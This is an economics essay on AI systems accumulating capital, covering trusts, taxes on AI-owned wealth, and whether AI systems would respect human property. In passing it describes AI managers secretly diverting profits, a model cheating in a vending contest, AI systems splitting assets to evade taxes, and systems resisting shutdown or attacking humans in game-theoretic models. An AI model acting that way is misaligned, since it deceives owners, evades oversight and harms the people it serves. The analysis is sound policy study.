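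Shareholders can lack control even when they know what is happening. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes, and a trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders cannot outvote the co-founders or the trust. People bought the shares anyway, presumably because they expected to profit. Shareholders in many companies have little say and still receive most of the surplus, so owners with weak control don't necessarily lose much.

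The effect on ownership depends on how much the managers divert. Taking 1 per cent of the assets each year has the same effect as a 1 per cent annual fee, and would leave an owner who otherwise kept pace with 61 per cent of the original share after 50 years. An AI manager would build up capital of its own only if it could hold what it took, perhaps in a secret crypto wallet. If it spent the money on unnecessary servers for the company, the shareholders would still own the servers.

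A loss of that size can be hard to notice. Suppose luck alone typically puts a manager's yearly result 5 percentage points above or below the index. If the manager also diverts 1 per cent a year, the total shortfall would take about 100 years to reach twice what luck would typically produce over the same period. An index fund should match its index to within a small fraction of a point, so the same diversion would be obvious in the first year. A human who cannot judge an AI manager's decisions therefore has good reason to prefer a fund that requires very few of them. But an index fund protects the holder only against a dishonest fund manager. If AI managers throughout the economy diverted profits from the companies in the index, the index itself would earn less, and the holder would have no better result to compare it with.

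Owners could pay other AI systems to audit the managers. Cheap copies would make it affordable to check every contract, which no human auditor can do. A more intelligent manager would not necessarily steal more, since a more capable auditor can also catch more. Christiano even expects it to become possible to design a manager with the owner's values, which human heirs and executives rarely share completely. But the manager and the auditor might have the same hidden fault, particularly if they were versions of one model. An owner may also have little reason to investigate a manager whose cheating raises profits, as Claude Opus 5's did in the vending contest.

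### A smaller share of a larger total

Owners can get richer even as their share of total capital falls. Suppose capital returns 30 per cent a year, and a family spends 3 per cent of its holdings each year while all other owners reinvest everything. With continuous compounding, the family's wealth grows at 27 per cent a year and everyone else's grows at 30 per cent.

| Years | Family's share, relative to the start | Holdings | Spending per year |
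|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $1 million | $30,000 |
| 10 | 74% | $15 million | $450,000 |
| 25 | 47% | $854 million | $26 million |
| 50 | 22% | $730 billion | $22 billion |

After 50 years the family's holdings have grown about 730,000-fold, but its share has fallen to about 22 per cent of its original level. The family could have kept its share by spending nothing, but then it would have had no benefit from its wealth during those years.

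The 22 per cent figure applies to one family whose wealth is small compared with that of all other owners. If every human behaved like this family and AI systems began with 1 per cent of all wealth, humans would still own about 96 per cent after 50 years. AI systems would need 153 years to own half.

Barnett argues in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* that a peaceful decline of this kind could be acceptable. He distinguishes it from a violent one, in which AI systems kill people or take what they own. Many aristocrats stayed rich or got richer during the Industrial Revolution even as their class lost its dominance, some of them by investing in industry. He also thinks that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems would deserve legal freedom for their own sake. People let children grow up and gain influence, and he sees no reason to treat a mind differently because it is artificial.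 Beren, who also expects humans to get richer as their share falls, is much less happy about losing control of the future.

Christiano warned against assuming that AI systems would return this generosity. Wanting to share the future with other kinds of minds is a human preference, and he saw no reason why machines should automatically have it.

Wealth in dollars is also a poor guide to how much people can buy of something in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose the family rents a plot of land for $10,000 a year, a third of its spending, and rents rise in step with the world's total wealth. After 50 years the rent is about $33 billion, more than the $22 billion the family spends in total. The family can buy far more machine-made goods than before but can no longer afford the plot. If all owners spend the same fraction of their wealth on land, each gets land in proportion to their share of total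 wealth, so the family would end up with 22 per cent as much land as it had at the start.

This objection is weaker for people who already own their homes, and it would take effect slowly if AI systems wanted different land than people do. Much of the price of a city home comes from being near other people, which an AI system might not pay for. AI systems and people would compete more for farmland and sites with cheap energy. Trammell and Patel think the share of world income that goes to natural resources may stay low for a long time, so at first rents need not rise as fast as total wealth.

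Political influence also depends on a group's share of wealth wherever groups compete for it. If AI systems spent ten times as much as humans on persuading voters, humans would gain little from spending a thousand times more than their grandparents had. Trammell and Patel observe that two private firms produce 60 to 80 per cent of America's carrots without adding much to income inequality, but they think highly concentrated ownership of capital would bring a worrying concentration of political and military power. The blog No Set Gauge, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, describes the best outcome as a much richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone would live very well but people without much capital would have no chance of affecting the wider world.

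People do not lose their votes when they lose wealth, and Beren expects human political power on Earth to outlast human economic power. Governments could pass on some of the gains to people who owned very little. That would protect humans only while they held most of the votes and governments still obeyed election results. Christiano thought machines might well win significant political representation in at least some states. If they did, humans would have a smaller share of the votes as well as of the capital, and less power to stop others from taking what they still owned.

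## What has limited earlier fortunes, and what taxes and rules could do

Some people have always saved more than others, and over centuries small differences in growth compound into large ones. A family that owned a millionth of the world's wealth in 1500, and whose fortune outgrew everyone else's by 3 per cent a year, would have owned half of the world's wealth by about 1960. No family did, so either nobody keeps up such a lead for long, or something keeps breaking up the fortunes of those who do.

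### Founders, heirs and foundations

Patel asked why greedy titans of industry would not continue to exist, and Imas answered that in the past they had built libraries. Patel thought they gave their money away mainly because they were about to die. Some leave it to children who manage it worse and often fail to keep up even with economic growth. Others care more about accumulating money than about their children having it, so they hand it to a trust.

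Trammell said that economists call such losses dissipation shocks, though he admitted that a foundation's spending isn't really a shock. Trammell and Patel suggest in their essay that the losses could disappear if people never died or had more control over what their descendants did with the money.

Patel had another explanation, which would apply even if heirs spent nothing. Before index funds existed, heirs had to pick investments, and a very small part of the economy of a century ago accounts for most of the value created since. A fortune that missed that part would have stagnated. He said the Rockefeller heirs would be trillionaires by now if the family had been able to index the economy.

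John D. Rockefeller's fortune peaked at about $900 million in 1913, a little over 2 per cent of American output that year. The same share today would be around $700 billion, but published estimates of the family's present wealth are nearer $10 billion. On these rough figures, gifts, taxes, spending and missed investments have shrunk the fortune relative to the economy by almost 4 per cent a year.

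An owner that avoided such losses would gain on everyone else without saving more. Suppose a family's wealth would outgrow the economy by 3 per cent a year, except that an heir squanders half of it every 30 years. This lowers its growth by 2.3 percentage points a year, so the wealth of an AI system that invested and spent like the family but had no heirs would grow faster by that amount. By the growth-gap rule, if all human wealth behaved like the family's, the AI system would need about 570 years to turn $1 billion into half of all wealth.

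### Owners built to last

Medieval English lords lost out when land passed to the church, because the church did not die. A lord collected a payment when a tenant died and the heir took over the land, and he controlled the estate while an heir was a child. He lost both rights in practice once a monastery held the land. In 1279 the Statute of Mortmain (from the French for "dead hand") banned gifts of land to religious bodies. The Crown sold licences to make such gifts, so the statute slowed the church's growth and raised revenue. Landowners also avoided the ban by giving land to trustees who held it for a monastery's benefit, until Parliament extended the ban to these trusts in 1391. The monasteries kept most of their land until Henry VIII's government closed about 800 religious houses between 1536 and 1540 and took what they owned.

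The Scottish Law Commission describes in a paper on trusts how Peter Thellusson, one of the richest merchant bankers in England, tried to build a lasting private fortune. When he died in 1797, he left modest sums to his family and about £600,000 in trust. The trustees had to reinvest all the income in land until every son, grandson and great-grandson who was alive or already conceived at his death had died. Three male descendants would then divide the total. According to a court report of the time, the trust could reach £19 million in 70 years at 5 per cent interest.

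The last of the nine named people died in 1856, when the trust had run for almost 60 years. At 5 per cent a year, it should have held about £11 million by then, but in 1859 it held little more than half a million.

Lawyers and administrators took much of the difference. Thellusson's family sued within nine months of his death, and the disputes lasted about 60 years, produced more than 950 court orders and cost some £150,000. The Court of Chancery also supervised the trust's ordinary business. In July 1833, Lord Lyndhurst told Parliament that the estate's income had been £23,959 in 1803 and £24,165 in 1832 (Hansard). By his figures, the trust had reinvested an average of only £11,078 a year over the previous twelve years, because management and court expenses absorbed the rest.

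Costs may not fully explain why the trust's income failed to rise. Reinvesting £11,000 a year should still have raised it somewhat, but the trust had to buy land, and farm rents fell after the wars with France ended in 1815. Its income in 1803 was only about 4 per cent of £600,000, so the forecast of 5 per cent was too high from the start. Lyndhurst also had a reason to stress the waste, because he was asking the House of Lords to let the family manage the estates.

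In 1800, before anyone knew how the trust would turn out, Parliament passed the Accumulations Act to prevent "posthumous avarice", in a phrase of the time. The Act limited how long anyone could order a trust to save its income, for example to the giver's own lifetime or to 21 years after the giver's death. At 5 per cent a year, a fortune would multiply by 2.8 in 21 years, compared with almost 19 over Thellusson's 60 years.

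When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to lend to young married craftsmen. Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records* gives his forecast for Boston, which assumes growth of 5 per cent a year. He expected the fund to reach £131,000 after a hundred years, when the managers were to spend £100,000 on public works. The remaining £31,000 would grow to £4,061,000 by the end of the second century, when the city and the state would share it.

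Boston's fund did fairly well at first. In January 1894 its managers handed over $329,300 for public works, about three-quarters of Franklin's £100,000 target at the 1790 exchange rate. By 1907, when the city built a technical school with the money, the sum was $438,742, almost exactly the target but about sixteen years late. Franklin's heirs had delayed the division with an unsuccessful lawsuit, and then a court ruled that the aldermen running the fund had no authority over it.

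According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?*, Philadelphia's fund held $172,350 in 1907, less than a quarter of what Franklin had projected. The article attributes the shortfall in part to the decline of apprenticeship, since Franklin had designed the loans for men who had learned a trade that way. TIME's *Ben's Bad Calculation* attributes it to borrowers who defaulted in the mid-nineteenth century. The city spent $133,076 of the money, and the remaining $39,000 or so grew to about $2 million by 1990. That is 4.8 per cent a year, close to Franklin's assumption, so nearly all of Philadelphia's shortfall dates from before 1907.

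| Trust | Start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thellusson | £600,000 in 1797 | £19 million after 70 years | Little over £500,000 in 1859 |
| Franklin, Boston | £1,000 in 1790 | About $18 million after 200 years | About $4.5 million in 1990 |
| Franklin, Philadelphia | £1,000 in 1790 | About $18 million after 200 years | About $2 million in 1990 |

The Boston total comes from Woltman's *Benjamin Franklin’s ‘Penny Saved’ Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities* (1990). *Ben Franklin’s Bequest Helps Students Pay for College* (Los Angeles Times) explains that after the second century, each city kept about a quarter of the money and the rest went to its state, with no restrictions on its use. Franklin had therefore planned most of the depletion himself. Spending three-quarters of a fund once a century lowers its average growth by 1.4 percentage points a year.

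Some long-lived institutions have done well. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's finding that America's largest university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with endowment size. Piketty credits better managers and a wider choice of investments. But endowments exist to fund universities' spending, which limits how far they can outgrow everyone else's wealth.

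### Which losses an AI owner would escape

An AI system would have no heirs to spend its fortune, though a developer that replaced it with a less thrifty model could have much the same effect. An AI owner could also move its money when a line of business declined, whereas Franklin's managers had to follow his 1789 instructions even as apprenticeships declined. An AI system would lose this flexibility if it locked its own rules to keep its successors thrifty.

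Cheap AI labour would probably cut the cost of running an estate, which absorbed more than half of the Thellusson income, but the number of lawsuits depends on how many people think they have a claim. Thellusson's will took years to defend even though it was valid. An AI system with a large fortune and no human beneficiary might attract claims from its developer, from former customers and from anyone who doubted that it could own property.

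Bad loans would hurt an AI lender as they hurt Franklin's funds, but they would reduce its share of capital only if other investors did better. Seizure would limit an AI's wealth as fully as it limited earlier fortunes, because it doesn't depend on bad management. Henry VIII could take the monasteries' property however well they managed it.

The Accumulations Act would have done little against an AI owner. It restricted what people could order in a will or a trust deed, but an AI system that is still running can decide each year to save. Legislatures have been removing such limits anyway. In 1983 Manitoba abolished its restrictions on how long a trust's purposes can last, and England dropped its rule against accumulation under an Act of 2009. The Scottish Law Commission notes that South Africa never had such a rule and does not seem to have suffered.

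Human savers benefit from this too. Trammell and Patel point out that it is already easier than it once was to keep descendants from quickly spending an inheritance, and expect families to invest more in such arrangements as automation approaches. A family trust in Manitoba might now succeed where Thellusson's failed, if its trustees cost less.

### Taxing the growth gap

A yearly tax on wealth works like a permanent dissipation shock of known size. If it falls only on AI-owned capital,

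new growth gap = old growth gap − tax rate

In the earlier case of a 3-point gap, AI systems start with $1 billion against $500 trillion and earn the same return as people but spend less.

| Yearly tax on AI-owned wealth | Growth gap | Years to half of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 points | 437 |
| 1% | 2 points | 656 |
| 2% | 1 point | 1,312 |
| 3% | 0 | Never |

If everyone paid the same 3 per cent, both groups' wealth would grow more slowly, but the gap between their growth rates would stay at 3 points. A uniform wealth tax would therefore not by itself stop a patient owner from gaining share. The government could give the revenue to people who own little, but this would raise the human share only if they saved some of it.

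The kind of tax also matters when returns are high. At a return of 8 per cent, the pension fund that pays out three-quarters of its income grows by 2 per cent a year, while an AI owner that saves all of its income grows by 8 per cent. A wealth tax of 6 per cent on the AI owner would close that gap, but at a return of 80 per cent the tax would have to be 60 per cent. An income tax of 75 per cent would close the gap at either return, because it takes the same fraction of income as the fund pays out.

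Trammell and Patel also suggest forcing heavy savers to spend. American foundations already have to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets a year, and the government could require the same of individuals. Trammell and Patel note that a 5 per cent minimum would do little to limit fortunes if interest rates were many times higher. They also expect some owners to "spend" on things close to investment, such as research. An AI system that wanted computing power for its own sake could comply especially easily, since buying chips would count as spending while adding to its capital.

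### The case for a global capital tax

Trammell and Patel's main recommendation is a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They think full automation would remove the usual reason for letting people keep most of what they earn, because the economy would no longer depend on anyone's hard work. They also agree with Piketty that people regard income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages.

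They accept that the tax would discourage saving, which would drive growth in an automated economy. The tax would therefore slow growth permanently, which it does not do today. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everybody, would avoid this. But they think it would still let ownership concentrate completely, since someone who never consumes would never pay it.

One argument for inheritance taxes is that people care less about money they leave behind than about money they will spend themselves. About half of what people leave is money they had not yet spent because they died sooner than they had planned, so taxing it discourages saving relatively little. But an inheritance tax would raise nothing from an owner that does not die. Taxes on land and other natural resources would still apply to an AI owner, and land cannot be moved abroad to avoid them, but they could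 raise only a limited amount because a small share of income goes to such resources.

Capital can leave a country that taxes it, and Trammell and Patel expect this to become easier. Today an investor facing a new tax usually cannot ship a factory abroad, but can build the next one elsewhere. If the investor starts with equal amounts in two countries, earns 5 per cent a year and puts all new investment in the country with the lower tax, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. At a return of 100 per cent, this takes less than a year. Capital moves even faster when equipment goes out of date quickly, and Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 per cent of their value a year.

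Factories that need no workers could also go almost anywhere, perhaps even into international waters or space. Low-tax countries are easy to pressure now because they are small. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to weaken its banking secrecy by threatening a 30 per cent tax on payments to banks that hid American account holders. But a tax haven full of factories that build copies of themselves might soon have a larger economy than the countries threatening it.

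Governments can partly avoid this problem by taxing residents on everything they own anywhere in the world. This works because, as Trammell and Patel say of investors generally, people care much more about where they live than about where their capital is. An AI system might not care where it runs, and it could move to a computer in another country in the time it takes to copy a file. But governments could still tax the land and machines it owned within their borders.

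### Albrecht's objections

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) argues that workers could end up paying a tax on capital even if every country adopted it. The argument assumes that savers insist on a minimum return, say 4 per cent after tax. If governments take half of all income from capital, investments have to earn 8 per cent before tax. People build fewer machines until machines are scarce enough to earn that much. Workers then have less equipment, so they produce and earn less, while savers still get their 4 per cent. A worldwide agreement would stop capital from moving abroad to avoid the tax, but people could still choose to save less.

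Albrecht sees a contradiction here. Trammell and Patel's forecast needs capital that multiplies readily wherever returns are good, but such capital also disappears readily when governments tax it. He also doubts the forecast itself. For capital's share of income to reach 100 per cent while human work keeps some value, the return on capital must stay above what savers require, however much capital accumulates. Rapid progress makes that harder because equipment becomes obsolete sooner. If machines lose 30 per cent of their value a year and savers want a 3 per cent return on top, even the trillionth machine must earn 33 per cent of its value a year. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital receiving 70 or 80 per cent of income and workers the rest.

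His warning about wages is strongest during the transition to full automation, while most people still work. After that, there would be few wages left to reduce, though the economy would still grow more slowly.

The argument also depends on who is saving. If humans need a return of 5 per cent to keep accumulating and AI systems need only 2 per cent, like the impatient and patient households in Becker's economy, a tax that lowers everyone's return to 4 per cent will stop humans accumulating but not AI systems. A capital tax at a single rate could therefore speed up a shift to AI ownership. However, an AI system that saved the same share of its income at any return would bear the tax itself, and a government that taxed only such systems could raise money without reducing their saving rate.

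### A tax on AI-owned capital

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out what the tax rate should be if AI systems already owned everything. For an earlier stage, when machines do the work but people still own and consume most things, they prefer taxes on consumption. Those taxes would fail once AI systems used most resources for purposes no sales tax could reach.

In one model, a single AI entity owns all the capital and cares about its own projects. Output is proportional to capital, so returns don't fall as capital grows. The entity spends part of its resources on its projects, which don't benefit humans and which they can't tax. People's only income is tax revenue, and they consume all of it.

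Suppose the entity's capital would multiply by G in a year after its own spending, and the government takes a fraction τ of the result:

human consumption = τ × G × capital

next year's capital = (1 − τ) × G × capital

A higher tax gives people more now and less later. Korinek and Lockwood assume that each 1 per cent rise in consumption is worth the same to people however rich they are, and that people value next year's well-being at β times this year's. The tax rate then affects people's lifetime well-being only through

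ln(τ) + (β / (1 − β)) × ln(1 − τ)

This is highest when τ equals 1 − β. With β at 0.96, the best tax is 4 per cent, the same as the rate at which people discount the future. Taxes of 1 per cent and 10 per cent are about equally bad for people, because a 1 per cent tax raises too little now and a 10 per cent tax leaves too little to grow.

The best tax does not depend on the machines' productivity or the AI entity's goals, but only because of the assumption about how people value consumption. If extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer, with a θ of 2 instead of 1, and capital would grow by 20 per cent a year after the AI entity's own spending, the best tax rises to about 11 per cent. This is because people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to postpone consumption. Korinek and Lockwood would also tax rents at close to 100 per cent where officials could identify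 them, since this would not discourage investment.

This tax would not return any capital to humans. In the example with 20 per cent growth, $100 billion of AI capital becomes $120 billion, the 4 per cent tax takes $4.8 billion, and the AI entity starts the next year with $115.2 billion, still owning all the capital. To stop that capital from growing, the government would have to take a sixth of the total after growth each year. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's choice to deciding how much fruit to pick from a growing tree. They assume that the entity pays the tax and has no other country to move to.

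The same rate could do more if a government introduced it early. A 4 per cent tax on AI-owned wealth alone would more than cancel the 3-point gap in the table above, but it would barely reduce the 49-point gap that the savings formula gave for an economy with returns of 100 per cent.

Governments could also own capital for the long term. Korinek and Lockwood list sovereign wealth funds among the preparations to make now, because a public fund can share the gains from AI without discouraging private saving. A fund that reinvested nearly everything would not fall behind AI owners. But it would need better protection than Franklin's bequest had in Philadelphia. Philanthropy Roundtable reports that the city first planned to spend its $520,000 share on promoting tourism.

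### One fortune in a thousand companies

A tax or cap based on an owner's size works only if the authorities can tell where one owner ends and the next begins. Solum (2026), in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, reproduces the abstract of a November 2026 paper on this difficulty by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. Zucca writes about accidents rather than taxes, and asks who pays when an AI entity with legal personhood causes more harm than it can pay for.

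A common safeguard is to make every company hold a minimum amount of capital. Zucca argues that such rules become less effective because AI entities cost almost nothing to create. Suppose an owner has $10 million to set aside and runs 1,000 delivery robots, any of which might cause a $1 million accident. A victim can collect the full $1 million if one company owns all the robots, but only $10,000 if the owner splits the robots and money equally among 1,000 companies, each of which may still meet the legal minimum. With ten robots per company, the victim can collect $100,000, so the owner still avoids 90 per cent of the claim.

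Zucca adds that many entities may run on the same model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once. Capital rules that require only that a company be able to survive all but the worst 0.5 per cent of years, as insurance regulation does, give owners almost no reason to prevent such rare, shared failures. He would add together the liabilities of all entities under common control and make developers pay for harm that defects in their models cause.

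An AI system could avoid many limits on wealth by splitting its assets among companies. Under a wealth tax that charges nothing on the first $10 million and 5 per cent a year on the rest, an AI system with $10 billion would owe about $500 million a year. If it spread the money over 1,000 companies, each would hold $10 million and owe nothing. Registering the companies at $500 each would cost $500,000. A $1 billion cap on what any AI system could own would be even easier to avoid, because the same fortune would fit into ten companies.

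Human owners also try this by spreading money among relatives, but they have a limited number of relatives. Zucca's remedy would catch the simple case, in which one system controls all 1,000 companies. It would miss 1,000 copies of a thrifty model that each owned $10 million and acted independently, even though they might save and invest identically.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes to make AI owners visible by creating a new kind of corporation for AI systems and giving each corporation a unique identifier. Anything an AI system did under a corporation's identity would count as that corporation's own act, so a victim would know whom to sue. But a tax office could not tell from the identifiers how many corporations held parts of the same fortune, and the corporations' human owners would keep limited liability.

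A flat tax on all AI-owned capital avoids the counting problem, because 2 per cent of $10 billion is $200 million however many companies hold it. The tax could still spare ordinary people by giving every living human an allowance of, say, $10 million. AI systems would get no allowance, so they would gain none by copying themselves. They could try to use people's allowances by having them hold assets on their behalf, as the monasteries did with trustees before 1391, but each of those people would then have a legal claim to the money.

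Ownership caps can work the same way if they apply to a group. American law limits foreigners together to a quarter of an airline's voting shares. A similar law could limit the total share of farmland or power plants whose chain of ownership does not end with a human. Officials would have to trace each chain to its end, but they would not have to decide whether a thousand copies of one model were a thousand owners or one.

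## Whether property rights would hold as ownership shifted

Property rights, like taxes and ownership caps, work only while courts and officials enforce them. The growth-gap rule assumes that AI systems and humans both keep whatever they save. But AI systems that became strong enough might seize the capital they did not yet own instead of waiting for compound growth. Humans who saw their share falling might confiscate AI-owned capital first.

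### Fear of being next

Guive Assadi argues that AI systems with their own assets would leave human property alone, even if they could easily take it. He compares humans' position to Alaska's. Excluding federal holdings, property there is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war against the state. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because seizing Alaskan property would make every other owner wonder whether theirs was next. People who expect to lose what they build stop building, so even owners who lost nothing would find less to buy.

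Assadi's main historical example is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, under which the state took over industry without compensation and requisitioned food from peasants. In a February 2026 interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP, he said that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and the population of Moscow and what is now St Petersburg by almost 60 per cent. Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, so the confiscations explain only part of the collapse. The comparison with AI is also limited because the Bolsheviks took property from people whose work the economy needed. Filan asked why AI systems would care about the property of humans who no longer produced anything.

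Assadi answers that AI systems will become obsolete too. He imagined three grades of AI, the weakest of which still does some useful work. If the stronger grades took everything humans owned because humans were useless, the weakest would expect to lose its own savings once progress made its work useless. It would therefore oppose the seizure. Even a top grade that could never become obsolete might decide against taking human property, because the other grades might refuse to work for it or demand higher pay.

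Filan objected that the top grade could destroy the weaker grades and run copies of itself on their computers. Assadi replied that the weaker grades could wreck those computers first. He added that some simple jobs may always suit small, cheap models, in which case the top grade would have to replace the ones it destroyed.

The argument is strongest if AI progress continues long after humans have stopped working. AI systems that had reached a limit and never expected to be replaced would have less reason to see themselves in the humans' place. Assadi suggested that changing fashions and business methods might make old systems obsolete even then, but he called this very speculative.

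### When the fear would fail

AI systems would have this fear only if there were many of them and they could not fully trust one another. It would disappear if one system got so far ahead that it needed nobody else, which could happen if AI systems rapidly improved their own software. Whether such improvement speeds up depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Assadi thinks r for recent AI is about as likely to be above 1 as below it, though he calls the estimates extremely noisy. He puts the chance of a sudden acceleration at only 5 to 10 per cent, because recent progress also relied on more chips and data, which would be in short supply during one.

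Perfect coordination among AI systems would also remove the fear. Assadi doubts that they could coordinate this well, because even fully rational parties fail to reach agreements when they have private information or cannot bind their future selves. Two AI systems might jointly build a third, which he calls a treaty bot, to enforce their agreement, but either could hide a flaw in the bot.

Assadi sees no reason why AI systems would unite against humans simply because they are AI systems, rather than humans and AI systems forming rival alliances that each include both. He thinks a split between humans and AI systems would become more likely if humans denied AI systems rights. He cites slave revolts that led to indiscriminate killing of free people, as in Haiti in 1804.

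### What conquerors took

Assadi reads history as showing that conquerors seldom take everything. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule in India. He also tells how Yelü Chucai, an adviser to the Mongols, persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead of killing them and turning their fields into pasture.

The closest case Assadi finds to a rational total seizure is the nineteenth-century colonisation of Tasmania. Colonists killed many Aboriginal people and forced most of the survivors into a penal settlement, where their numbers dwindled, although their descendants still live in Tasmania. Assadi thinks the outcome was so extreme because the technological gap was enormous and the two groups had never shared a system of property. Humans and AI systems would share one if the law let AI systems own things early enough.

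The Cherokees fit Assadi's argument less well. By his own account, they had adopted modern farming and an American-style government, and they had treaties with the United States. Thomas Jefferson's policy had been to teach tribes to live on perhaps a tenth of their land and then acquire the rest in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. Andrew Jackson's administration broke the treaties and sent the Cherokees to Oklahoma. Assadi thinks this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes learned not to trust American promises and fought on.

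But white Americans kept trusting their own land titles. They could see that the policy applied to Indians and not to them, so the seizure did little damage to the wider property system.

Settlers had begun moving onto Cherokee land before the government acted, which led Filan to worry about a chain reaction. He imagined that each AI system had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing some human property, and that the others would have less reason to hold back once one did. With 200 systems acting independently, the chance that at least one would seize property is 63 per cent. Assadi replied that AI systems might police one another to protect property rights, as the United States should have policed the settlers.

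### Taking from humans only

AI systems might draw a similar line between themselves and humans. In "Won't AIs need the rule of law?", part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems could consistently respect one another's property and still take human property, just as a man can take eggs from a hen in his barn without getting a reputation as a thief.

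They also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require the human residents to obey the mice's decisions. The arrangement plainly would not last, though nobody could say exactly when the humans would take over.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to have better ways of trusting one another than humans do. The systems might inspect each other's minds, or redesign themselves so that others could easily check their honesty. Humans could not join in, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a single AI might well come to dominate the world, in which case Assadi's argument would not apply.

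Filan raised similar objections in the interview. Assadi answered that people don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer. If they could, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes, an example he took from the researcher Katja Grace. Humans do understand trade, he said, and Amazon doesn't take the ice cream of a man selling it on a beach, even though he may never understand Amazon's corporate structure.

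Filan pointed out that animals have some sense of not wanting to be killed, and people kill pigs anyway. Assadi replied that animals don't observe a rule against killing either. He added that most people have never considered that later minds might judge them by how they treat pigs, whereas AI systems will know that more advanced systems are coming.

An ice cream seller is safe from Amazon partly because a law that let Amazon rob him would alarm every other small business. A seizure of human property would alarm AI systems in the same way only if they expected it to spread to them. A law that allowed seizure from useless owners would eventually apply to any AI system that became obsolete. If the law applied only to humans, AI systems would be alarmed only if they doubted it would stay that way, and they would doubt this less if they could read one another's intentions.

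Seizing one group's property can still cost others money. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites the Portuguese Inquisition, which took everything its victims owned and often pursued rich merchants of Jewish descent. Traders who had lent money to those merchants could not recover it, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. AI systems that had lent to humans or gone into business with them would have a similar reason to object if human property were seized, though that reason would weaken as humans came to own less.

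### Trade as a reason for peace

Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think AI systems and humans would stay at peace because both would gain from trade. They start from current law, which lets a company switch off or retrain any system whose goals differ from the company's. A capable system would have good reason to prevent that.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side can either attack, meaning it tries to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone. They chose the payoffs only to show how the outcomes rank.

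| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| **Humans leave AI systems alone** | Humans 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If AI systems attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. If AI systems don't attack, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Humans therefore do better by attacking in either case, and so do AI systems. Each side ends up with 1,000 when peace would have given it 3,000, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

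A right not to be deleted might not solve the problem, because it helps AI systems only by making humans worse off. With the payoffs above, humans could get AI systems to obey rather than rebel by giving up 1,500 of their 5,000. But if a successful attack were worth only 3,999 to humans, no concession would work, because AI systems would need more than 1,000 to prefer obedience. That would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving AI systems alone.

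Contracts can make both sides better off. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. The system also needs property rights, since it would gain nothing from the deal if anyone could take that computing time. In the model, each side gains 3 from every completed trade, so after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it would from a successful attack.

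| | AI systems attack | AI systems trade |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| **Humans trade** | Humans 0, AI systems 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, and by attacking if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AI systems rights would still help, by signalling that humans intend to trade.

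Impatience can put the target out of reach, though they leave it out of the calculation and suggest that including it would generally just increase the number of trades required. If each trade is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before, the total can never exceed 3 divided by that percentage. For the total to exceed 5,000, the discount must be below 0.06 per cent per trade. That limit is equivalent to nearly 20 per cent a year with one trade a day, but only 0.7 per cent a year with one trade a month.

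### If human labour loses its value

Only the payoff of more than 5,000 depends on humans having something to sell. The other numbers reflect who controls existing resources and what a fight would destroy, so they would be much the same if human work were worthless. Humans could sell land and other assets, but only until AI systems had bought what they wanted. If trade stopped after 1,000 deals, AI systems would have earned 3,000, less than the 5,000 an attack at the start could have brought them.

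Peace could fail even earlier if both sides knew when trade would end. Each would plan to attack just before the last deal. Each would also expect the other to do this and want to attack one deal sooner, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal, back to the first. Salib and Goldstein's result therefore requires that trade have no fixed end.

Some argue that human work could stay worth buying even if AI systems were better at everything. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 in billing, so she pays an accountant $300 instead. Similarly, an AI system that was short of chips might pay humans to look after its servers so that it could use its chips for more valuable work.

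Humans do need energy, however, so an AI system that was short of energy would do better to take the power supply and let them starve. Epoch AI expects land and energy to be the main constraints in the long run, so this argument for peace may be weakest then. Assadi's argument would still apply, because he assumes that humans might live entirely off their property.

### When a war would pay

Salib and Goldstein also illustrate how the cost of fighting discourages war. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning everything left. Each side can expect an average of 40 per cent of the original resources from fighting, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that. The table extends their example to other odds and other divisions of ownership. It counts only existing resources and ignores any dislike of risk.

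| AI systems' share in peace | Their chance of winning | Their expected share from war | Humans' expected share from war | Who gains from war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 8% | 72% | AI systems |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% | Neither |
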